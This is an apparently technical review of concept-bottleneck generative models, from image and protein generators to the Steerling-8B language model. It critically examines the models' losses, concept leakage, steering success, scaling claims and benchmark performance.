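Two vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. Suppose the "smiling" vector is (1, 0) for a smile and (−1, 0) otherwise, while the unknown vector is (0, 1) for a smile and (0, −1) otherwise. The cosine is zero in every image, so the orthogonality loss is zero, yet the unknown vector is enough to tell whether the image shows a smile. The loss still helps in practice. One GAN responded to 25.6% of edits with the full design, 19.9% without the orthogonality loss and 11.0% without the concept loss.

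To measure steering, Ismail and colleagues generated images until they had 1,000 in which a separate classifier did not detect a given concept. They then switched the concept on, regenerated the images and counted how many now contained the concept according to the classifier. An unmodified generator has no concept to switch on, so they compared their steering results with those of conditional generators, which receive the labels as an extra input or follow a classifier's guidance. They could still compare image quality with that of unmodified models.

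| Generator | FID, unmodified | FID, with concept layer | Steering, best conditional model | Steering, with concept layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.2% | 25.6% |
| Diffusion | 9.1 | 9.3 | 7.2% | 13.8% |
| VAE | 8.4 | 8.2 | 5.9% | 16.3% |

All the results are for 64 × 64 pictures of faces, and the steering test used eight concepts. The GAN's FID figures come from StyleGAN2, a stronger architecture than the one in the steering test. The concept layer barely reduces image quality, and it handles more concepts better than the alternatives. With 40 concepts, the GAN with the concept layer still responded to 23.1% of edits, while the two conditional GANs fell below 3%.

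Even so, about three in four edits fail in the best case. Success rates also vary widely between concepts. In the GAN with a concept layer, 53.7% of edits to "male" succeeded but only 8.2% of edits to "mouth open", compared with 13.5% for "mouth open" in one of the conditional GANs. When the researchers changed five attributes at once, the same conditional GAN did better overall, with 55% against 36% for the GAN with a concept layer.

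The layer's value as an explanation is harder to judge. A probability of 0.99 for "male" means that the layer detects the concept, but it does not measure how much the image depends on it, because the network that follows is nonlinear. Ismail and colleagues nevertheless treat the concepts with the highest probabilities as the most important to an image. They also edited two concepts in 50 images from the VAE, inspected the results themselves and found that 87% matched the concept values. For the same two concepts, the classifier test gave 14% for "male" and 19% for "smiling". It counted only images that initially lacked the concept, which may explain part of the gap.

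The layer is more clearly useful for finding mistakes in training data. Ismail and colleagues swapped the labels of the painters Thomas Kinkade and Van Gogh in one training set. Switching on "Thomas Kinkade" then produced pictures in the style of Van Gogh, which pointed to the faulty labels. The main practical burden is labelling the training images, although the GAN could be steered about as well with only 20% of them labelled.

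### A protein model with 718 concepts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, so a language model can treat each amino acid as a token. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained masked protein language models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters. The models use 718 concepts, including physical properties such as electric charge and annotations such as biological function.

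The model predicts all the concept values from one hidden state that summarises the whole chain. It multiplies each value by a learned vector for that concept and joins the results, z, to an unknown vector h̃ for the position it must fill. A single linear layer then produces the logits, so each logit is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and h̃. The training loss again combines a task loss, a concept loss and an orthogonality loss. Many proteins lack values for most concepts, and the concept loss skips the missing values.

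Because the final layer is linear, a biologist can check its weights against known chemistry. In the smallest model, the charge concept has negative weights for the acidic amino acids and positive weights for the basic amino acids arginine and lysine. Histidine has a larger positive weight for charge at pH 6 than at pH 7, which is consistent with its chemistry. The researchers also deliberately mis-scaled one concept, aromaticity. Its weights came out close to zero and, as expected from those weights, editing it had no effect.

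The architecture limits this transparency because the concept vector z is the same at every position of a protein, and so is its contribution to the logits. The vector can explain why the model favours acidic amino acids in a protein as a whole, but any reason for choosing one at position 40 and not at position 41 has to come through the unknown vector.

To edit a protein, the user finds the amino acids that most affect the concept. The model approximates the effect of masking each token by multiplying the gradient of the predicted concept value by the difference between the token's vector and the mask token's vector. The user masks the positions with the largest effects, changes the concept value and lets the model fill in the masked positions. Choosing positions this way made edits about twice as effective as choosing them at random.

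Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the missing amino acids. It is the exponential of the average −log p, so a perplexity of 3 corresponds to a choice among three equally likely tokens. On 10,000 antibodies, the 650-million-parameter concept model reached 2.48, against 3.41 for ESM2, a widely used protein model of the same size. ESM2 was trained differently, so the concept layer may not be the reason for the improvement. At 150 million parameters, the concept model (3.20) beat ESM2 (4.84) but did slightly worse than another unconstrained model, LBSTER (2.97), and than two conditional models trained on the same data (2.62 and 2.74), which received some of the true concept values as input.

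Control was much stronger than in the image generators. The tests covered 14 properties that software can calculate from a protein's sequence. Nearly every edit moved the property in the intended direction, compared with 50% by chance, and the average change was three times that of the conditional models. Edits to both water repellency and charge in the same protein moved both in the intended direction 94% of the time. When the task was to make the antibody drug siltuximab less water-repellent, the concept model came second to LaMBO-2, a system trained for that one goal. All these tests took place on computers, and changing a property that depends directly on the mix of amino acids is easier than changing what a protein does in the body.

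### Steering text with a few concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model. They used the labels of four text collections as concepts, giving each model between 2 and 14 concepts. Each concept has one neuron, whose activation cannot go below zero, and an unlabelled layer runs in parallel with these neurons. A final linear layer computes the logits from both.

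Sun and colleagues used adversarial training instead of an orthogonality loss to keep the concepts out of the unlabelled layer. A linear classifier tries to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer, while that layer learns to make the classifier give every concept the same probability. This would catch the hidden smile in the earlier example, because a linear classifier can detect a concept along any direction of the vector. It could still miss information that no linear classifier can detect.

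They steered the model by setting one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check the text's topic or sentiment. They measured fluency by the text's perplexity under the unmodified Llama model.

| Text collection | Concepts | Steering success, with / without adversarial training | Perplexity, concept model / ordinary fine-tuned model |
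|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 82% / 57% | 116.2 / 84.7 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 95% / 69% | 13.0 / 6.6 |
| AG News | 4 | 85% / 52% | 18.3 / 12.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 76% / 21% | 37.6 / 41.5 |

Adversarial training accounts for much of the control, especially with 14 concepts. Sun and colleagues call the perplexities similar because text that isn't fluent can reach about 500. That description understates the difference for Yelp, where perplexity nearly doubles. Most of the Yelp increase comes from the concept layer, since the model without adversarial training already had a perplexity of 12.4. On the film reviews, adversarial training caused the main increase, from 59.2 to 116.2.

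With two concepts, the layer can show that a review is positive and which words this makes more likely. Nearly everything else about the sentence, including its subject and grammar, comes from the unlabelled layer. Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four such neurons, two that detect whether a request is harmful and two that control whether the answer is harmful. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its answers changed as intended in 91% of edits.

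A concept layer can also fail because the user sets it to the wrong values. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) studied a related design in which each attribute has a code of 32 numbers. A trained component, the injector, turns these codes into changes at every layer of a language model. The model had to write reviews with a chosen combination of four attributes, such as sentiment and type of cuisine. One way to find a code is to adjust it until the model's own concept classifiers predict the desired attributes.

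The classifiers detected the desired attributes in the adjusted codes, but the generated text barely reflected them. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the reviews had the right attributes 41.5% of the time, compared with about 42.5% by chance. Bing and Shao then trained a small network to output the average code of training examples with the desired attributes, which raised accuracy to 81.7% on the same model and test. The adjusted codes had been several times farther from the training codes than these averages were, and they changed the hidden states about 40 times as much as the code of a real review did. Penalising this distance during the adjustment raised accuracy only to 52.9%.

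This is an example of the validity condition from Guide Labs, because the edit used values that training had never covered. Bing and Shao limit the finding to models with a trained injector, which Sun and colleagues' model does not have. In a comparison on the same base model, their design produced the right attributes for a combination absent from training 61.5% of the time, against 68.7% for the strongest published method.

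### Concept leakage

Keeping concepts out of the residual is not enough, because the named variables can also leak information about other concepts, as the "sports" variable did about gender. Suppose a "smiling" score averages 2 for smiling men and 4 for smiling women, and is negative for everyone else. The score identifies smiles perfectly, so the concept loss is low. But the score also gives the next layer information about gender, so a user who changes it from 2 to 4 to get a broader smile may also make the face look more female.

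Almudévar and colleagues argue that this follows from the objective. The concept loss requires each variable to contain enough information to predict its concept but does not penalise additional information. A variable that encoded the entire image would satisfy this loss, so in their view the standard model has no real bottleneck.

Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a loss that predicts the variable from the concept label, in the opposite direction to the concept loss:

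L_min = Σ_j KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j))

Here p(z_j | x) is the distribution of the variable for an input x, and q(z_j | c_j) is a target distribution that depends only on the label. Both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and for a yes-or-no concept the target mean is 3 for yes and −3 for no. The KL is then half the squared distance between the two means. In the "smiling" example, the scores of 2 and 4 each incur a penalty of 0.5, which disappears only when all smiling faces have a mean score of 3 and the variable therefore no longer reveals gender.

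They tested the loss on classifiers that identified the shape of an object in computer-drawn rooms, with the object's colour and size as the only concepts. They measured how much the concept layer revealed about other properties, beyond what the concept labels did. In the standard model, the layer removed 18% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours and 21% about the viewing angle. Adding the new loss with a small weight cut these figures to 2.5% and zero, and the model still identified every shape correctly.

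That perfect accuracy is a sign of leakage. An object's colour and size do not determine its shape, and a variant limited to yes-or-no concept values named about 30% of the shapes correctly. For accuracy to reach 100%, the variables for colour and size must still have contained information about the shape. A larger weight reduced accuracy to 32%, roughly what the concepts alone can support. Almudévar and colleagues regard such a drop as the result an incomplete concept list should produce, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who needs the classifier to work.

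The argument of Almudévar and colleagues is also relevant to generators, which they did not test. In the image generators of Ismail and colleagues, both vectors for a concept are computed from h, so the "smiling" vector can contain any information in h, and the orthogonality loss does not prevent this. Almudévar and colleagues found that classifiers with this type of concept layer sometimes leaked more than ordinary classifiers with no concepts. The protein model is less prone to leakage because each concept passes on only one number times a fixed vector, although that number can still leak information. The minimal loss may also suit generators better than classifiers, because a generator's residual channel can carry the information that the loss removes from the named variables. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding such a channel to their classifiers in future work.

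### Adding a concept layer to a finished generator

Developers can add a concept layer to an image generator that is already trained. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) insert a small concept bottleneck autoencoder, or CB-AE, into the generator and train only the CB-AE. Its encoder turns an internal vector w of the generator into concept scores plus 40 unlabelled numbers. Its decoder rebuilds w from them, and the rest of the generator produces the image from the rebuilt vector. Because the image is produced through the concept layer, the layer counts as intrinsic under the causal test of Gao and colleagues, even though the generator was not originally trained to be explainable.

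The CB-AE learns from the generator's own images, which an existing classifier labels. One group of losses compares the rebuilt vector and image with the originals, and another compares the concept scores with the classifier's labels. The remaining losses train the edits directly. For example, the training procedure swaps the scores for "smiling" and "not smiling", generates a new image and penalises the CB-AE if the classifier does not detect the change.

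Training the CB-AE took 14 hours on a V100 graphics processor for StyleGAN2, compared with 50 for a concept model built from scratch. For a diffusion model it took 29.5 hours instead of 240. These savings apply only when a trained generator already exists. On the eight-concept face test, 47.1% of edits made through the CB-AE took effect in a GAN and 23.1% in a diffusion model, compared with the 25.6% and 13.8% that Ismail and colleagues reported. On bird images, the GAN's rate was slightly lower than theirs, at 19.9% against 21.3%. Kulkarni and colleagues took the earlier figures from Ismail and colleagues' paper because they could not reproduce them with the released code.

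The method that takes less compute reduces image quality more. Inserting the CB-AE into StyleGAN2 raised its FID from 7.66 to 9.52, while building the concept layer in from the start raised FID only from 9.0 to 9.1. The two experiments used different face datasets, so only the changes in FID can be compared, and only roughly.

Kulkarni and colleagues can avoid the loss of quality with another editing method. They search for a small change to w that makes the encoder detect the desired concept, then generate the image from the changed w without using the decoder. This raised steering in the GAN to 59.9% and left StyleGAN2's FID at 7.67. The method resembles the procedure that failed for Bing and Shao, but it probably works here because a strict limit on the change keeps w close to a vector the generator produced itself. However, the image no longer passes through the concept layer. The concept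 controller, a version that needs even less compute, has no decoder and trains in 6 hours. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that it provides control without making the generator inherently interpretable.

In diffusion models, even the full CB-AE operates only during roughly the last 40% of denoising, because the concepts are too hard to detect in very noisy images. The earlier steps, which determine much of the layout, run without it.

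Instead of human labels, the method can use CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to label the generated images from the concept names alone. With CLIP's labels, the success rate of edits in StyleGAN2 fell from 40.3% to 20.6%. These rates don't measure whether an edit also changed something else. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that adding a smile might also change the person's hair colour, and their test would still count the edit as a success.

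## A concept layer in an eight-billion-parameter language model

Steerling-8B has 33,732 concepts, whereas the concept layers described so far had at most 718, and those for ordinary text at most 14. *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February post in which Guide Labs released the model, describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Madsen and colleagues published the full technical account later that year. Two of them, Ismail and Adebayo, had also worked on the image generators with concept layers, and Steerling-8B keeps the same basic design of named concepts plus extra channels for everything else.

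### Labelling the training text

A concept loss requires labels, and Madsen and colleagues found no existing collection broad enough for a general-purpose model, so they built a labelling system called Atlas. They took a sample of 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut it into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens for prose and 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small, an openly available language model, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. For a passage on how a video game generates rare Pokémon, the tags included "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to".

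The result was about 14 million distinct tags, many of them near-synonyms. Another model turned each tag into a vector, with similar meanings close together, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into 80,000 groups. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, belong in the same group. Madsen and colleagues discarded roughly 17,000 groups that Mistral-Small rated as incoherent, had it name and describe the rest, and merged those that meant nearly the same thing. This left about 33,600 concepts for content. They then added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for demographic references and 8 for alignment-related material. Science accounts for 38% of the library and medicine for 8%, which reflects the mix of text it came from.

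A smaller annotator model learned from 2.3 million of the labelled chunks and then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. Its labels are noisy. Mistral-Small rated how relevant the labels were to their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.62 for the original tags to 2.94 for the annotator's predictions on new text. Madsen and colleagues count a score of 2 as a success, although the judge's instructions describe 2 as "weakly present". They justify this low bar on the grounds that later stages can merge surplus tags but cannot recover missing ones. That reason doesn't apply to the annotator, whose labels go straight into training. Mistral-Small was also judging labels derived from its own tags, although people who rated tags and concepts for a sample of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

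### Whether people recognise the concepts

Mistral-Small could have given fluent names to groups of tags that no person would recognise as an idea. To check, Madsen and colleagues listed the words most characteristic of each concept's chunks, ranked by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "goalkeeper" is 100 times as common in chunks labelled "football" as in the corpus as a whole, its lift for "football" is 100.

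Nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts, without the names. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of the ratings, 55% were 4 or 5 and 17% were 1 or 2. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. The names of similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers had chosen them, so the raters were not approving every plausible phrase.

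The names therefore describe the word lists well, at least in this sample. But the lists came from text that Atlas had labelled, so a good match between "football" and its word list does not show that the variable called "football" inside Steerling-8B encodes only football. Madsen and colleagues say that the study validates their naming method, not each concept.

### From hidden state to logit

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion language model that works on blocks of 64 tokens. Each token attends to all tokens in its own block and in earlier blocks. The model generates text by starting with a block of 64 mask symbols, filling in the position where it is most confident, and repeating this until no masks remain. It then moves to the next block. Madsen and colleagues preferred diffusion partly because the mask gives input attributions a baseline the model has seen in training, and partly because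 concepts often span several tokens, which a diffusion model can predict together.

The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. At each position it takes the hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and passes on

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

A small network takes h as input and gives each named concept i an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. Each named concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ of the same dimension as h. The known part, k̂, is the sum of the products kᵢKᵢ over the named concepts. The model computes the unknown part, û, in the same way from 101,196 further concepts that have no labels, so training determines what they represent. The residual is ε = h − k̂ − û.

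The logit of a token y therefore splits into the same three parts:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the model is computing the logit for the word "goal". The concept "football" has an activation of 0.9, and its vector has a dot product of 3 with the output vector for "goal", so it contributes 2.7. "Sports news" contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the unnamed concepts add 4.8 and the residual adds 1.5, the logit is 10. In the final model, only the 32 most active named concepts and 128 unnamed ones contribute at each position, so there are at most 160 concept contributions plus the residual. To explain a longer passage, the software adds up each concept's contributions over the tokens in a chunk.

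A large contribution does not always make a word more likely, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. If "football" added 2.7 to the logit of every candidate word, it would not change their probabilities. To explain why the model wrote "goal" instead of "point", one has to compare the contributions to both logits.

The system can also retrieve training text that resembles an output. It averages the model's hidden states over a generated chunk, and a small network maps the average into the vector space where all 11 billion training chunks are indexed. The system lists the nearest chunks as sources. Madsen and colleagues say these matches are similar to the output but did not necessarily cause it.

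### The four losses

The language-modelling loss is the usual one for masked diffusion, except that the output layer receives h̄ instead of h. Training adds three losses, each with a weight of 1.

The concept loss compares the activations of the named concepts with the annotator's labels. Each label applies to a whole chunk, so the model first combines the activations k_{c,t} of concept c at the masked tokens t into one probability:

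k_c(chunk) = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_{c,t})

This is the probability that the concept appears at least once if the tokens are independent. For activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.64. If the concept is labelled as present, the loss is −ln 0.64, or 0.45. If it is not, the loss is −ln 0.36, or 1.02.

One confident token can satisfy this loss, but so can many weak activations. A hundred masked tokens with activations of 0.01 each give a chunk probability of 0.63, almost the same as in the example. The loss therefore doesn't train the model to identify which words express a concept. It also counts a concept as absent when its label is missing, even though the annotator was trained only on labels for concepts that were present. If the annotator misses a concept, the loss penalises Steerling-8B for detecting it.

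The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent whatever the named ones leave out. It is the squared distance between û and h − k̂*, where k̂* is the known part that the correct labels would produce. If the known part were correct and û equalled h − k̂*, the residual would be zero.

The independence loss discourages the known and unknown parts from carrying the same information. It sums the squared covariances between each dimension of k̂ and each dimension of û, so it is zero when the two parts have no linear relationship, but nonlinear relationships can remain. For example, if z is distributed symmetrically around zero, z and z² have zero covariance even though z determines z². The loss also compares the known part as a whole with the unknown part, so it can't detect concept leakage within a named variable.

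Training also alters the three parts directly. Residual dropout randomly removes some of ε, at a rate of 10% in the main training run and 30% later, to discourage the output layer from relying on it. Teacher forcing replaces the predicted known part with the correct one, k̂*. The model needs this early on, when its predictions are poor. It also limits leakage, because a value computed from a label can't carry extra information from the network. The probability of replacement starts at 1, falls to 0.5 and eventually reaches zero, since no labels are available when people use the model. Training similarly replaces the unknown part with its target, h − k̂*.

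The teacher-forcing schedule strongly affects the named concepts. In a trial with a model of about one billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues reduced teacher forcing of known concepts to zero during the main run. The model's general ability did not suffer, but the match between concepts and the words they promote stalled near 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, instead of rising to about 3.7.

### What the exact decomposition guarantees

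The three parts always add up to h because the designers define ε as the part of h that the concepts don't account for. The equation would hold even if every concept vector were random, since ε would make up the difference.

In normal generation, the model doesn't drop or replace any part, so the output layer receives h unchanged. Madsen and colleagues state this identity in an appendix comparing models with and without the residual. The identity is awkward for the nativeness condition because deleting Steerling-8B's concept layer, like deleting a probe, would leave the generated text the same unless someone was editing a concept at the time. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes the layer as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", which is hard to reconcile with a residual that restores everything the concepts miss. *Graphical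 Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), an outside paper that diagrams the architecture, notes that gradients can flow from the output straight back to the first input.

The layer still differs from a probe because it affects the model's training. When dropout removes some of the residual, the output layer receives an altered vector, and the language-modelling loss then rewards a hidden state that the concepts can reconstruct. However, a sceptical forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, compares the design to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer and argues that a loss which aligns activations with labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This is possible, because the concept loss rewards correct labels whether or not the output depends on the concepts.

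The effect of editing a concept also depends on whether the software recomputes the residual, ε, afterwards. In the "goal" example, setting "football" to zero while keeping û and ε fixed lowers the logit from 10 to 7.3, as the decomposition predicts. If the software recomputes ε after the edit, ε grows by the amount the edit removed and the logit stays at 10.

The value of the explanation therefore depends on how small the residual is and how much of the rest has a name. Madsen and colleagues measure the first of these with a score called concept contribution:

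(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Steerling-8B scored 0.876, so the residual made up about an eighth of the total magnitude on average. But the score counts unnamed concepts in full. In the "goal" example it is 8.5/10, or 0.85, although the named concepts supply only 37% of the logit. The published score doesn't give the named concepts' share, which readers of an explanation most need to know.

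To save memory, Steerling-8B builds the vectors for its unnamed concepts from two smaller matrices. In another trial, storing these vectors in full raised concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90 but did not change how well the named concepts matched their words. People can try to name the unnamed concepts after training, but this is post hoc interpretation, with the same uncertainties as naming the features of a sparse autoencoder.

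Another problem is that the score uses absolute values, so it can be high even when the known and unknown parts cancel. If they contribute 5 and −5 and the residual contributes 1, the score is 10/11, or about 0.91, although the residual alone accounts for the logit.

Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual from a model of about one billion parameters. Concept contribution then became 1.0 automatically, but the language-modelling loss rose and stayed higher. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, levelled off around 31% instead of 36% (chance is 25%). They kept the residual, which, at least at that size, held information that the concepts could not replace.

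### Whether the cost grows with scale

Guide Labs' central claim is that interpretability adds "a small, fixed offset" to the way a model improves with scale, rather than a growing penalty. To test it, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each of these four families, they chose four computation budgets, measured in arithmetic operations. At each budget they trained models of several sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens, and estimated which size produced the lowest loss.

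They then fitted L* = aC^α, where L* is the lowest loss at compute budget C. A more negative α means loss falls faster as compute grows. A second exponent describes how quickly the best model size increases with compute. A separate fit estimates the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its training set become. Brackets give 90% intervals where reported.

| Family | Exponent for loss | Exponent for best model size | Irreducible loss |
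|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

According to these exponents, ten times as much computation lowers the loss of an autoregressive model by 13% without the concept layer and by 15% with it. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the interpretable models would eventually overtake the others, although the exponents imply it. The concept library has the same size in every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B. The layer therefore holds back the smallest models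 most, which makes the improvement with scale look faster than it would otherwise be.

This explanation is reasonable, but it also weakens the main claim. If the models with concepts are still catching up from a bad start, their catching up could hide a real harm to performance that grows slowly. The estimates of irreducible loss don't show whether this is happening. They fall by about 0.7 in both pairs when the concept layer is added, even though the text is equally unpredictable, and the interval for the diffusion model with concepts runs from 0.14 to 2.47. Madsen and colleagues plot the losses of all four families but don't state the gap between models with and without the layer at the same amount of computation. That gap, and whether it widens, would be the most direct measure of the layer's effect on performance.

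The tests also span a smaller range of computation than the "three orders of magnitude" that Madsen and colleagues describe. For models with concepts, the four budgets run from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31, or about one and a half orders of magnitude. The range exceeds three orders only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used about 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no counterpart without a concept layer. The joint fit to the smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a fairly good prediction across a 250-fold increase in computation. It shows that models with concept layers improve predictably, but doesn't show whether they improve as much as they would without one.

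### Whether the concepts improve with scale

Madsen and colleagues also claim that larger models become easier to understand. They tracked concept contribution, the concept and independence losses, and a score called concept alignment. For the alignment score, they found the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most strongly and had Mistral-Small rate from 1 to 5 how well these match the concept's name and description. All four measures improved with more computation in both the autoregressive and the diffusion models.

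The trends are real but loose, with computation alone explaining between 49% and 75% of the variation among models. Fits that used model size and the number of training tokens as separate variables explained 62% to 94%. These fits suggest that alignment improves mainly with more text, while the two losses improve mainly with larger models. Several of the fitted curves level off exactly at the best possible value, which Madsen and colleagues take as a sign that the real limit cannot be determined from the small models.

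| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment, of 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The fit that described the small models more accurately predicted a much lower independence loss than Steerling-8B achieved. Madsen and colleagues describe the loss as better than predicted, but that is true only of the simpler fit.

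The alignment score of 3.77 is the best evidence that the named concepts are meaningful. A score of 4 means that the promoted words mostly represent the concept, and 3 means that they partly do. The main training run never rewarded this match directly. However, the language model that gave the ratings had also named the concepts.

The concept loss was 0.002, as predicted, but this figure is not very informative because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In its test on new text, the annotator assigned about eight labels per chunk. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. Other evidence suggests that Steerling-8B does better than this, but a loss given to three decimal places is not precise enough to show whether it does.

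None of these measures compares Steerling-8B with a conventional model. Concept contribution, for example, requires a concept layer, so a model without one has no score. The results support the claim that larger models with concept layers score better than smaller ones, but they do not test whether people understand Steerling-8B better than a conventional model with good post hoc tools.

### Performance against other models

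The main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 A100 graphics processors. Madsen and colleagues then did a shorter run, called mid-training, on 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. They compared the model with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
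| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The six other models average 57.8, which puts Steerling-8B about 11% lower, close to the "approximately 10%" that Madsen and colleagues report. The six vary widely, and Steerling-8B beats the two weakest but is almost 16 points behind the strongest. On MMLU it trails four of the six by at least 17 points.

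These figures can't show how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in their data, design and amount of training. LLaDA is the most similar model, since it also uses masked diffusion, and it scores ten points higher on average. Its larger training budget may explain the gap. The scores for the other models come mostly from their developers, who may have tested them differently. All six are older models, released between 2023 and early 2025.

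After training on instructions and answers, Steerling-8B fell further behind. It averaged 33.6 on six tests, against 45.4 for the five comparable models, a shortfall of 26%. The larger gap does not necessarily come from instruction training, because some of these tests were new and the model now had to generate its answers. The 10% figure doesn't apply to this version, which is the one people would normally use.

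### What went wrong in training

Madsen and colleagues openly report problems with the main run. Accuracy on MMLU and on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, peaked around the halfway point and then declined, with MMLU losing about a quarter of its peak value. A sharp rise in the independence loss showed that the named and unknown concepts became entangled in the final third of the run. The model was also weak at mathematics and code, and steering it through its concepts did not work reliably.

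They traced the fall in MMLU to the masking schedule. Training began with about 20% of the tokens masked and gradually raised this to 80%, and MMLU began to fall around the time the rate passed 50%. With most of a text hidden, the model had little context to learn from. A short experiment supports this explanation. Training the finished model on 10 billion more tokens with masking rates spread evenly raised MMLU from 29.8% to 41.6%, whereas the same amount of training with about 80% masking lowered it to 28.0%. The problem had not shown up in a trial on a small model, where the original schedule had looked slightly better.

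The evidence for why the concepts became entangled is weaker. The independence loss rose while masking was heavy and teacher forcing was declining, so the model had to rely on its own predictions with little context. Madsen and colleagues inferred the cause from this timing but did not test the two changes separately. In mid-training they added a second independence term, which keeps the residual as well as the unknown concepts separate from the named ones.

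| Measure | After the main run | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment, of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| MMLU | 29.8% | 46.4% | 44.6% |
| GSM8K | 14.0% | 44.4% | 49.2% |

Mid-training restored most of the lost ability. Code improved less than mathematics, with accuracy on the programming test HumanEval rising only from 4.9% to 8.5%. Mid-training also lowered the independence loss, but instruction training then raised it well above its level after the main run, although the same penalty was still in force. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may differ more between a question and its answer than between neighbouring passages of ordinary text, but they haven't tested this. The higher loss means that the contributions of named and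 unnamed concepts overlap more in the instruction-trained model than the mid-training results suggest.

### Steering through the concepts

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, a user adds the concept's vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to the hidden states of the masked tokens. The addition starts at a chosen layer and continues in every layer above it. The logit decomposition can't predict the result exactly, because the added vector passes through further nonlinear layers before the output.

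Suppressing a concept needs more care, because subtracting its vector lowers the logits of related words but raises those of words whose vectors point in the opposite direction. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the model began to favour unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They therefore combine subtraction from the hidden states with a direct reduction of the logits, applied only to words that the concept promotes.

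They tested steering towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral-Small gave each generated text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the main run | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after the main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
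| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training run, steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but it made the writing worse. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having been trained with an added concept vector. The edit failed validity, one of the five conditions.

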